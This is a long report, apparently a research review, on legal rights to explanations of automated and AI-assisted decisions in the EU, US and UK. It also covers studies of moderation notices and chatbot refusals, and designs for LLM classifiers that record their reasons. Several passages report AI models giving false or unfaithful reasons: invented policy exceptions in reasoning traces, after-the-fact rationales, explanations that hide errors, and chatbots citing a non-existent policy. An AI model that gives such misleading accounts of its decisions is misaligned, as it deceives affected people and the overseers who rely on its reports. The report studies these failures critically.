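The EU's AI Act fills part of that gap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the Act's Article 86 as an addition to the GDPR's rules. The article does not require the decision to be solely automated. Its current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, gives the right to an explanation to anyone affected by a decision that a deployer makes based on a high-risk system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, so they do not have to prove the harm before asking.

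The right covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates, assess creditworthiness or determine eligibility for public benefits, but not systems that detect financial fraud. A provider can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it only performs a preparatory task, but this exception does not apply if the system profiles people. A tool that summarises a claimant's health and work history to help assess eligibility may well be profiling the claimant.

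The deployer owes the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Suppose a benefits office refuses a disability claim after a caseworker reads a model's summary of the file. To explain the model's role adequately, the office would have to say that the model summarised the file and that the caseworker did not read the original documents. The main elements of the decision would include the eligibility rule, the facts that counted against the claimant and any evidence that the office discounted. With this explanation, the claimant would have a chance to notice if the summary had left out a doctor's letter.

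The phrase "main elements" in Article 86 could refer to what caused the decision, what justified it, or both. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that legislators added the article late in drafting. The paper applies the article to credit scoring, argues that technical methods for generating explanations are inadequate, and calls for a broad reading of "explanation" and for "justifiable AI". A refused borrower needs to know the lending rule as well as the inputs that lowered her score. But a justification alone would not be enough, since Article 86 also requires the deployer to describe what the AI system did.

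EU or national law can restrict the right to an explanation, and Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide that right. The GDPR already provides it for solely automated refusals like CK's, so the new article matters most when a person makes the final decision with help from an AI system.

### Whether Article 86 applies yet

Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and amended the Act without changing that date. However, its new version of Article 113 postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Those sections include Article 6(2), which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk. The right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems is therefore in force,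 but the rule that classifies those systems as high-risk does not apply yet.

An affected person could argue that she already has the right to an explanation under Article 86. The article refers to Annex III to identify the systems it covers, and the legislators could have postponed it along with the other rules they delayed. The law firm Steptoe notes that the omnibus changes the dates only of obligations it specifically addresses. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* likewise describes the postponement as limited to Chapter III. The legislators' reasons for the delay, mainly missing technical standards and national authorities, also have little to do with telling someone why an office refused her claim.

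A deployer could reply that Article 86 covers only high-risk AI systems, and that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until Article 6(2) applies. Even if claimants do have a right to an explanation, the duties that would make one possible are on hold until December 2027. Until then, the Act does not require deployers to tell people that a high-risk system helped to decide their case, or providers to give deployers the information they need to interpret its output.

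A deployer could also argue from Article 111(2), under which "this Regulation" applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new date of 2 December 2027 only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. Operators include deployers, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Read literally, the provision would exempt a bank from Article 86 for as long as it keeps such a scoring system unchanged. Recital 39 of the omnibus extends the grace period to new copies of an existing type and model, so even a bank that buys the system later could benefit.

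Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so the benefits claimant will have the right to an explanation by then. A private bank's customer may have to wait until the bank significantly changes its system. Nobody has settled what counts as a significant change when the system is built on a language model. Replacing the model probably qualifies, but editing a sentence in the prompt may not, even if the edit reverses decisions. Deployers can avoid these disputes by answering requests for explanations now.

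### Newer EU rules for loans and platform work

Two EU directives impose some of the same duties, with clearer dates. Under the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, a consumer can ask a lender for a clear explanation of a creditworthiness assessment that involved automated processing of personal data, even if the assessment was only partly automated. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give her view and request a review. Member states had to apply the rules from 20 November 2026, so a borrower in a country that met the deadline does not have to wait for Article 86 to apply.

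The Platform Work Directive of 2024 entitles people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, to an explanation of decisions that an automated system makes or supports. If the platform restricts, suspends or closes a worker's account or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Like the duty in Article 17 of the DSA, this duty applies even if nobody requests the reasons, which helps people who do not know that software was involved. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

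### Adverse action notices in the United States

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to send an adverse action notice when they refuse credit or worsen the terms of an existing account. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to send the notice. The notice must either state the lender's reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days.

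The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Regulation B expressly rejects statements that the applicant failed to meet "internal standards" or did not reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. If an applicant was refused a loan because of the age of her car, the notice must include that reason, even if she cannot see what the car's age has to do with repaying a debt. However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

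The commentary accepts several ways of finding the principal reasons in a scorecard. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the cut-off:

| Factor | Average near the cut-off | Applicant | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| Time in job | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Missed payments | 30 | 12 | 18 |

In this invented example, the notice would list income after missed payments and time in job.

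A language model that reads an application and recommends a refusal awards no points, so the lender cannot calculate which criteria lowered the applicant's score. The model can list reasons, but the lender needs evidence that the recommendation was based on them. If the model only fills in a scorecard, the lender can calculate which criteria lowered the total, but it still has to check that a label such as "financial stability" is specific enough and accurately describes what the model rated.

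In a 2022 circular on complex models, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that administers Regulation B, rejected the defence that a model is too complicated or opaque for the lender to identify specific reasons. It also warned that methods that approximate a model's reasons after the fact may be inaccurate, and that the lender must be able to validate them. In a second circular on such models, in 2023, the Bureau warned lenders against picking the closest item on the regulation's sample form when it does not reflect the real reason. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the notice may have to describe the kind of business or goods concerned.

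In May 2025 the Bureau withdrew much of its guidance, 67 documents in all, including a circular on algorithmic scores in employment. The two circulars on credit models do not appear to have been among them. Even if they were, lenders would still have to give specific and accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpret.

Federal law entitles job applicants to less explanation than credit applicants. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that rejects someone because of a background or credit report must give her a copy and tell her which agency supplied it. Employers have no general duty to explain why they preferred other candidates, so an applicant whom a language model ranked last may get no explanation. People who receive public benefits have stronger protection. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held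 that the Constitution requires the state to give recipients adequate notice of its reasons before it cuts off welfare payments. This requirement applies whatever technology the agency used.

### Colorado and California from January 2027

Some of these gaps will narrow in two states on 1 January 2027. Colorado's new law on automated decisions, signed on 14 May 2026, replaces a 2024 act that never took effect. The new law covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, including public benefits. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), deployers must tell people when they are dealing with a covered system. If the outcome is adverse, the deployer must describe the system's role in plain language within 30 days. The person can then correct factual errors in their data and request human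 review.

The law applies to systems that "materially influence" a decision. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the output must affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor, but the system need not make the decision on its own. A model that ranks CVs for a recruiter could therefore fall under the law. Applicants cannot use the right of correction to change opinions, predictions or scores. A candidate could correct a wrong employment date that the model used, but not the model's rating of her experience as "limited".

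The Colorado Department of Law published a draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) in August, and the final rules will determine how much a notice must contain. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that the draft required notices to state the system's specific role and the principal reasons for the outcome, and treated generic references to "internal policies" as insufficient. This would extend a standard close to Regulation B's to jobs, housing and benefits.

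In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues that several provisions of the revised draft of 6 October exceed the statute and that companies need at least twelve months after the final rules to comply. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, which Crenshaw considers too vague to plan around. The attorney general must adopt the rules by 1 January, the day the duties begin. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the law, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the start date.

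People in Colorado will not be able to sue under the new law itself. The attorney general enforces it and, until 2030, must give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. Deployers must keep compliance records for at least three years, which should help an investigator compare the notice with what happened.

California's rules, made under the state's privacy law, are final. They apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue, and only to systems that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. The rules do not apply if a reviewer understands the output, considers it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. The same CV-ranking model could trigger duties in Colorado but not in California. California's list of covered decisions also excludes public benefits.

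Where the California rules apply, the business must explain, before using the system, what categories of data affect the output and what role humans play. On request, it must tell a person how the system processed her information, including the parameters and the output, and how the business used that output. It must also offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions tools. Californians who ask can thus learn more about the system than Colorado's law guarantees.

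### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

In return, the organisation must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act does not specify how detailed this information must be. People also keep the right to ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. UK courts may take *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and *SCHUFA* into account but are not bound by them, because both judgments came after Brexit. A British customer in CK's position would have a good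 argument for an explanation of the procedure actually applied, but a court might not adopt the same test.

### The duties compared

| Law | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Affected person, on request, normally within a month | Since 25 May 2018 |
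| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Creditworthiness assessment involving automated processing | Explanation of the assessment, including its logic, risks and effect on the decision | Consumer, on request | National rules due to apply from 20 November 2026 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Decision that an automated system makes or supports | Explanation of the decision; written reasons for restricting an account or refusing pay | Platform worker; written reasons without a request | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
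| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decision based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, except critical infrastructure | Role of the AI system and main elements of the decision | Affected person, on request | 2 August 2026, but classification of the systems applies from 2 December 2027; possible exemption for older systems |
| US Regulation B | Refusal of credit or worse terms on an existing account | Specific principal reasons | Credit applicant or borrower, usually within 30 days; the lender may instead offer reasons on request | In force |
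| Colorado's 2026 act | Adverse outcome that a covered system materially influenced | Role of the system and the person's rights; principal reasons under the draft rules | Affected person, within 30 days | 1 January 2027, subject to litigation |
| California's privacy rules | Significant decision by a system that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Notice before use; on request, how the system processed the data, its output and how the business used it | Consumer, including job applicants | 1 January 2027 |
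| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision and ways to contest it | Affected person | Since 5 February 2026 |

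## What affected people expect from an explanation

These laws are based on the assumption that an explanation helps the person who receives it. Researchers have tested this mainly on Reddit, where volunteer moderators of communities called subreddits decide whether to explain a removal. There is less research on chatbot refusals, and studies of rejected applicants mostly use hypothetical cases. The studies also differ in whether they measure people's desire for an explanation, their sense of fair treatment, or their ability to notice a wrong decision. A person may want an explanation and feel more fairly treated after getting one, but still not notice that the decision was wrong.

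### Users who lost a post

*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed their posts. About 60% disagreed that the removal was fair, and 24% agreed. In their written answers, 37% said they did not understand why their post was removed. Reddit did not automatically notify users of removals, and 42% learned of theirs only from the researchers' invitation. One participant did not mind the removal, but wrote that "it's not ok that I didn't get informed".

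About 40% of the participants said they had received an explanation. They were more likely to consider the removal fair, with a standardised coefficient of 0.38 (0 would mean no association) after adjusting for demographics and Reddit history. The association with willingness to post again was much weaker, at 0.09. Recipients who learned something new from the explanation rated the removal as fairer than other recipients did. It made no significant difference whether recipients thought a person or a bot had sent the explanation.

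These associations do not prove that explanations made people feel better. Moderators may explain clear violations more often than doubtful ones, and only 8% of the users invited took part, most of them young men. According to the paper's abstract, people who read the community's rules were more likely to find the removal fair, but in its results they were less likely to (−0.31). People who found the rules clear did rate removals as fairer. Someone who has read the rules and believes she followed them has more reason to object. The woman who quoted the slur shouted at her brother would be in that position if she knew the policy's exception for condemnation, and she would learn nothing new from a notice that only repeated the ban.

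Experiments can separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the kind of case. *Common sense or censorship* compared giving no explanation, a link to the community guidelines, and a specific explanation, using representative samples totalling 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. Sending people to the guidelines reduced their trust and their sense that the outcome was fair. Respondents also considered algorithmic moderation more transparent than human moderation, especially when they saw no explanation. They had learned no more about the algorithm's reasons than about the human's, so how transparent people find a decision is a poor measure of what an explanation tells them.

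Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received explanations were less likely to have later posts removed. According to the paper's abstract, explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. A newer study of about 10,000 users in 40 subreddits, reported by Alsup (2026) in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, found that users broke fewer rules and earned more upvotes after a removal, and that the effect was stronger when they had received an explanation or guidelines.

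Another large study complicates the advice to explain more. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 11.8 million moderation messages that Reddit users received between 2021 and 2025. It estimated how likely each user was to post far less afterwards ("self-censorship"), to keep attracting moderation ("resistance"), or to do neither ("compliance"). On a scale from 0 to 1, compliance was 0.045 higher after messages from bots than after messages from individual moderators, and 0.078 higher than after messages from shared team accounts. The difference persisted within each type of violation, so the bots' easier cases don't fully explain it. More than half of the bots' messages concerned account problems, such as being too new to post, compared with about a sixth of the others.

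Longer and more elaborate messages were associated with more resistance, especially for harmful or illegal content, while messages that gave causal reasons were associated with less. Moderators may write at length to users they expect to cause trouble, so shorter messages would not necessarily have reduced resistance. Resistance was close to zero for the typical user in every group.

"Compliance" is a doubtful measure of success when the removal was a mistake. If the woman posts about the bus again and the classifier removes that post too, the second removal counts towards resistance under the researchers' method. If she keeps posting but stops quoting abuse to condemn it, she counts as compliant, even though the policy allowed her original post. These studies measured attitudes, later posts and later removals, but not whether an explanation helped anyone win an appeal.

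### Users refused by a chatbot

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Wester and colleagues in which users found brief refusals more frustrating and less useful than replies that gave information or redirected them.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared more kinds of reply. In the study, 480 people in the United States each rated eight exchanges, 3,840 in all. For each exchange, participants read a request, such as one for classic jokes, and an innocent or malicious motive for it. They then saw one of five types of reply, which the table illustrates using the example of a flyer criticising a minister.

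| Type of response | Invented example | Participants' ratings of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't help with that." | Worst |
| Refusal with a reason | "I can't help because I don't write attacks on named politicians." | In between, and slightly better than redirection, especially on transparency |
| Redirection | "I can't write that, but I can suggest some resources on civic participation." | In between |
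| Partial compliance | A vague flyer about good government that never mentions the minister | Best of the four refusals |
| Full compliance | The flyer | Best overall |

Partial compliance lowered positive ratings, such as helpfulness and satisfaction, less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Ratings depended most on whether the response matched the participant's expectations, and hardly at all on the motive. Participants played a role and saw a single reply to each request, so the study cannot show how people react when a chatbot repeatedly blocks work they need to finish.

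Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance, but in their version the answer is deliberately vague and the user is never told that the model has declined anything. A user who receives a vague flyer may think the chatbot writes poorly and so have no reason to ask which policy applied or to try another service. A better reply would give as much help as possible and state what it left out, although the experiment did not test this combination.

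The experiment also did not test whether the reasons were true. A user who sees only the refusal she received could find a false reason more satisfying than none, such as the supposed policy on named leaders that some chatbots cited to the Oversight Board.

### Applicants turned down by an automated system

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns and colleagues ran three experiments on hypothetical automated decisions, including loan applications. They compared several styles of explanation, such as listing how much each factor counted or describing a similar past case. The style affected how just people thought the decisions were mainly when they could compare several styles. When they saw only one, differences between the scenarios mattered more. Real applicants normally see only one explanation, so its style may matter less to them than designers hope. Some participants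 objected to being judged by generalisations about other people, an objection that no style of explanation removes.

The participants in these experiments had not been denied a loan or a job, so their answers are weak evidence of what rejected applicants do next. The study also predates current language models.

Applicants start with less information than users whose posts are removed. Those users know what they wrote and can compare it with the policy. An applicant refused a loan may not know which data the lender held, so an explanation that gives only the lending rule won't help them find an error in that data.

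### Do people mainly mind the outcome?

There is good evidence for part of the sceptical argument that people who lose will resent a decision however well someone explains it. Zheng's participants preferred full compliance to every kind of refusal, even when their assigned motive was malicious. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), US Facebook users judged decisions on disputed posts. The researchers attributed each decision to contractors, algorithms, expert panels or juries of users. Agreement with the decision affected its perceived legitimacy more than the process did. However, the experiment did not vary how well the decisions were explained.

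In the 2019 Reddit survey, one model predicted perceived fairness from how long users had spent on the post, whether they had expected the removal and whether they had noticed it. It accounted for about 22% of the variation, while a model based on features of the explanation accounted for about 4%. The second model included only people who had received an explanation, so it shows that differences between explanations mattered little but doesn't measure whether receiving one made a difference.

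Better wording is therefore unlikely to satisfy most people who receive an unfavorable decision. But when the decision is mistaken, satisfaction is the wrong test of an explanation. The woman is right to object to the platform removing her post, and a good explanation would show her that it had overlooked the exception. This might make her angrier but also more likely to win her appeal.

### Empty explanations

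People sometimes accept a reason that contains no information. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the request was to copy a few pages, 60% agreed without a reason, 93% agreed when told "because I have to make copies", and 94% agreed when given a real reason. When the request was larger, 24% agreed with or without the empty reason, compared with 42% for a real one. People seem to pay more attention when a request inconveniences them more, so a rejected borrower might well notice that "you did not meet our criteria" explains nothing.

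A language model's explanation can sound specific, which makes its shortcomings harder to notice. Truss and Schmitt (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts meant to explain a machine-learning system's output, with and without text that a language model had written about them. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 on five-point scales. These increases in people's own ratings are modest and do not show that people understood the system any better.

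*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones when they couldn't check them. Models' reasoning traces, summaries of those traces and explanations written after the answer could all make wrong answers harder to detect. Explanations that gave points for and against the answer produced the least false trust. A deployer that judges its notices by user satisfaction could therefore choose the ones that make its mistakes hardest to detect.

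### An experiment on reporting illegal content

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested a similar idea on people who report posts. Article 16 of the DSA requires platforms to let users report illegal content and give their reasons. The researchers recruited 489 people in Germany and kept 450 after exclusions, 150 for each of three versions of a reporting form. One version had no AI assistance. The other two had assistants that the researchers present as forms of language-model support. A conventional explainable-AI assistant highlighted one legal provision and gave a short rationale, while an "evaluative AI" assistant showed arguments for and against several provisions without selecting any.

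Each participant saw ten harmless posts and two illegal ones, based on German cases about matters such as hate speech and drug sales. In the two assisted groups, the advice was right for one illegal post and deliberately wrong for the other. When the evaluative assistant was wrong, it gave stronger arguments for the incorrect provision.

| Result | Conventional assistant | Evaluative assistant |
|---|---|---|
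| Correct provision when the advice was wrong | 46% | 74% |
| Correct provision when the advice was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median decision time when the advice was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The difference in the first row is large and statistically significant, but the one in the second is not. The evaluative assistant helped most when the wrong provision closely resembled the right one. Trained raters found no reliable difference in the quality of the reasons written by the three groups, although the paper's abstract says that the conventional assistant "can degrade" users' reasons.

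In the experiment, people often accepted a single recommendation that came with a plausible rationale, and seeing the opposing case helped them resist it. A removal notice resembles the conventional assistant's recommendation because it gives one rule and one rationale. A notice that also gave the case for an exception might help users spot errors.

But nobody in the experiment had a post removed, and the researchers did not measure whether people felt fairly treated or could appeal. A user whose post has been removed knows what she meant by it and already has a reason to doubt the notice. The result therefore probably applies more directly to moderators who check a classifier's decisions than to users like her.

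### What consumer and digital-rights groups demand

BEUC, an umbrella group for more than 40 European consumer organisations, sets out its demands in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). The paper concerns Article 86 of the AI Act and decisions about matters such as credit, insurance, housing and jobs. BEUC wants EU guidelines to tell deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. It also wants a deployer that thinks it owes no explanation to have to say why within a short, fixed time. BEUC says the explanation should cover the system's purpose, the specific data used and how that data led to the outcome. It should also help the person decide whether to complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act.

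The paper makes a legal argument and contains no data on consumers, but the Reddit survey supports its first demand. If 42% of users did not notice that their own posts had disappeared, many applicants will not realise that software assessed them, and they can't ask for an explanation of something they don't know about.

BEUC expects too much when it suggests that an explanation could reveal biased data or poor validation, since bias usually shows up only across many cases. A deployer could tell a customer it has refused whether and when it tested the system for bias, but an authority would have to check the tests.

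Digital-rights groups have made similar demands of platforms for years. The Santa Clara Principles, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others published in 2018, call for notices that identify the content and the clause the platform says it violated, state how the platform detected it, and explain how to appeal. Article 17 of the DSA now requires much of this in the EU. EDRi goes further and objects to the use of systems whose operators cannot understand their logic, which a notice could not resolve.

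### Needs to check an explanation against

The studies and demands suggest six needs. Some have more evidence than others, and the fifth is the least tested on affected people.

1. The person learns without asking that someone has decided against her, or that a chatbot has withheld part of an answer, and whether software was involved.
2. She can see which passage or data counted against her, so that she can correct a mistake.
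3. She learns which rule the deployer applied and why any relevant exception did not help her. A link to the full policy is not enough.
4. The stated reason is the one that actually led to the decision. She usually cannot check this herself, so the deployer has to test it.
5. In a close case, she can see what counted in her favour as well as what counted against her.
6. She knows what she can do next, who will review her objection and by when she must make it.

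## Designing the decision so that its reasons are recorded

A deployer can tell someone the real reason for a decision only if it knows what the system based the decision on and has kept a record of it. Engineers largely settle this before the first case arrives, when they choose where in the process the reasons come from. They have four main options:

| Design | Steps | What the deployer can truthfully report |
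|---|---|---|
| Verdict explained afterwards | The model gives a verdict. The deployer then asks it for reasons. | The input, the policy supplied and the verdict |
| Reasoning before the verdict | The model writes a reasoning trace, then a verdict. | The same, plus the text that preceded the verdict |
| Facts and rules | The model answers factual questions. Ordinary software applies a written rule to the answers. | The answers and the rule that turned them into a verdict |
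| Interpretable model | People or simple software fill in fixed fields. A scorecard or short list of rules gives the verdict. | The fields and exactly how each one affected the verdict |

### A verdict explained afterwards

The easiest design to build is a prompt that states the policy and asks a language model for only a verdict. The deployer can change the policy by editing the prompt. The verdicts can also be very accurate. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) tested language models by giving them a definition of hate speech and asking for a verdict without an explanation. The results were scored with macro-F1, which gives hateful and harmless texts equal weight and has a maximum of 1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 0.976 on HateCheck, a set of short, purpose-written test cases that includes replies opposing hate, and 0.776 on real posts from Twitter and Gab.

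When someone asks for the reason for a decision, the deployer can ask the model, but reasons written after the decision cannot have produced it. For the post about the bus, the deployer knows only that it supplied the policy and the post, and that the model returned "remove". If the deployer needs a reason it can defend, a person has to read the post and decide the case herself, and the deployer can then give her reason for the decision she made.

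### Policy classifiers that reason first

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a policy classifier that anyone can download in a larger or smaller version. The deployer supplies a policy and the content to classify, and the model writes a reasoning trace before its label. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced ready-made policies for the model.

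OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which the model received several policies at once and had to label each text correctly under all of them. The larger version succeeded on 46.3% of the texts, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5 Thinking and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal model. Accuracy on individual policies is higher than these figures suggest, because a single wrong label counts as a failure for the whole text. With five policies, a model that was independently right 86% of the time on each would score about 47%.

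The report also states that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for "automation at scale", but according to the report, running it on everything a platform hosts is slow and expensive. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its Safety Reasoner examines. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, the approach suits nuanced subjects, risks with few labelled examples, and cases where explainable labels matter more than speed.

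The most important limit for explanations is that the model's traces can include invented material, even language that does not reflect the policy supplied. This can happen because OpenAI did not train the model to make its traces look good, as it wants them to remain useful for understanding how the model reasons. A trace could, for example, cite an exception that does not exist. Simple software can catch that by comparing each quoted clause with the policy, but finding out whether the trace influenced the label takes other tests. OpenAI's model page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, says that the raw reasoning is not meant for general users, so a deployer shouldn't paste it into a notice.

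NVIDIA's classifier can reason before giving a label or give only the label. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) report the same average score (0.85) for both modes on policies written by the deployer. Because reasoning takes longer, they recommend the label-only mode where speed matters and the reasoning mode for audits and policy review. But if a platform removes a post in the label-only mode and runs the reasoning mode when the user complains, the reasoning trace comes from a different run, so it explains the removal after the fact and cannot have led to it. Forms, scanned pages and charts are the model's main source of false alarms, which matters for benefits offices.

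Some classifiers produce a shorter record. *LPG* (2026) describes a guardrail, a model that checks what goes into or comes out of another model. It analyses the intent of the content, selects and checks the relevant policy items, then gives a verdict with the numbers of the items violated. These numbers are easier to check than a page of reasoning, but the output will not show when the model fails to select an item that contains an exception.

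### Guardrails that argue both sides

A model that starts by arguing for removal may never consider exceptions. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) try to prevent this with Arbiter, a guardrail that judges whether a user's prompt is safe. Arbiter writes the best case that the prompt is harmless, then the best case that it is harmful, and then compares them. It then picks the stronger case, labels the prompt and, if the prompt is unsafe, lists the words that made it so.

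With ordinary training, arguing both sides lowered accuracy in eight of nine tests compared with a version that did not reason at all. The researchers then changed the training so that the long reasoning text no longer outweighed the few words that matter most, such as the label. With this training, arguing both sides beat one-sided reasoning in seven of the nine tests, mostly by small margins. It took 0.66 seconds on one processor, compared with 0.07 seconds for giving a label directly.

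Two people read the reasoning for 200 prompts. The declared winner matched the final label in 99.5% of cases, but the written comparison supported that label in only about 85%. One possible cause is that the researchers took the winner in each training example from the correct label, even if the comparison supported a different label. In about one case in seven, a deployer that quoted the comparison as its reason would be quoting text that did not support the decision.

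The two opening arguments may be more useful to a human reviewer than to the model. In the experiment on reporting illegal posts, people were much better at resisting wrong advice when they saw arguments for several legal provisions instead of one recommendation. A moderator who sees "she quotes the word to condemn it" next to "the post spells out a slur" at least knows to decide whether the rule allows quoting a slur to condemn it.

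### Extracting facts and applying written rules

The deployer can ask the model narrower questions instead of asking for a verdict, and let ordinary software combine the answers. *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling* (2022) used this idea before today's classifiers existed. It broke a moderation policy into properties for software to look for, such as the target of the abuse. It also added a property for the writer's negative stance, so that models could recognise people who quote hateful words to reject them.

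For the post about the bus, the questions could be:

| Question | Correct answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the post spell out a slur? | Yes | The word itself |
| Does the slur refer to a protected group? | Yes | It is a slur for an ethnic group |
| Is the writer quoting someone? | Yes | Quotation marks, and a stranger shouted it |
| Does the writer condemn the quoted words? | Yes | She writes that nobody should have to hear that word |

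The rule is to remove the post if slur AND protected group AND NOT (quoted AND condemned). With these answers, the exception applies and the post stays up. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 combinations of answers, and only three lead to removal. The policy team can read all 16 and confirm that it wants each outcome. The software then applies the rule the same way every time. If the platform removes a post, it can report the answers and the rule that produced the removal, but not why the model gave a particular answer.

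Language models are less dependable at this step, at least when exceptions have exceptions. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) compared models with a rule engine made by Aethis, the company behind the paper. In one invented law, spacecraft crew need 500 flying hours and a licence (A). People aged 60 or over are exempt (B), but not on orbital missions (C), and anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless (D). An applicant qualifies if A OR (B AND NOT C) OR D. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of 68 cases wrong, each time rejecting someone who qualified. A prompt designed to fix the problem reduced these wrong rejections to 4 but led the model to accept 20 people who did not qualify. Models have improved since then, and they should rarely misapply a rule as short as the one for slurs. The engine still has the advantage of not needing to be retested after every model update.

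The engine is exact only in how it applies the rule. As Simpson and colleagues acknowledge, someone must first find the right source text and turn it into a correct rule, and the engine will repeat a badly written rule's mistakes in every case. Their test also supplied the facts in ready-made fields, so it did not measure how well a model extracts facts from ordinary text.

A model can help write the rules. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), a model reads a lending policy paragraph by paragraph and stores each requirement with its conditions and formal exceptions. The method in *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) also stores the passage each rule came from, so a deployer can cite it, but the paper warns that its filters may miss duties spread over several bullet points. People should check the result, because models can misjudge how rules relate.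 In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on platform policies, for example by asking whether an exception overrides a ban. The best model scored 64.8 out of 100, compared with 86.7 for human experts.

The factual questions need testing too, and some are much harder than others. Lu and colleagues gave models posts that combined images and text and asked which conditions of a policy each post met. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82.8 on conditions about visible content but only 67.4 on conditions about purpose, such as sharing something to raise awareness. In the post about the bus, a model will easily find the slur but is more likely to misjudge whether the writer condemns it, which decides the case.

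Small error rates add up across questions. If the model answers each of the four questions correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it would get all four right for about 81% of posts like this one. For about 9%, it would miss the quotation or the condemnation, and the software would wrongly remove the post. For the remaining 10%, the post would stay up but the record would contain a mistake, such as an answer that there was no slur. A deployer that checked only the verdicts would not notice those mistakes, so it needs a test set with a correct answer for every question.

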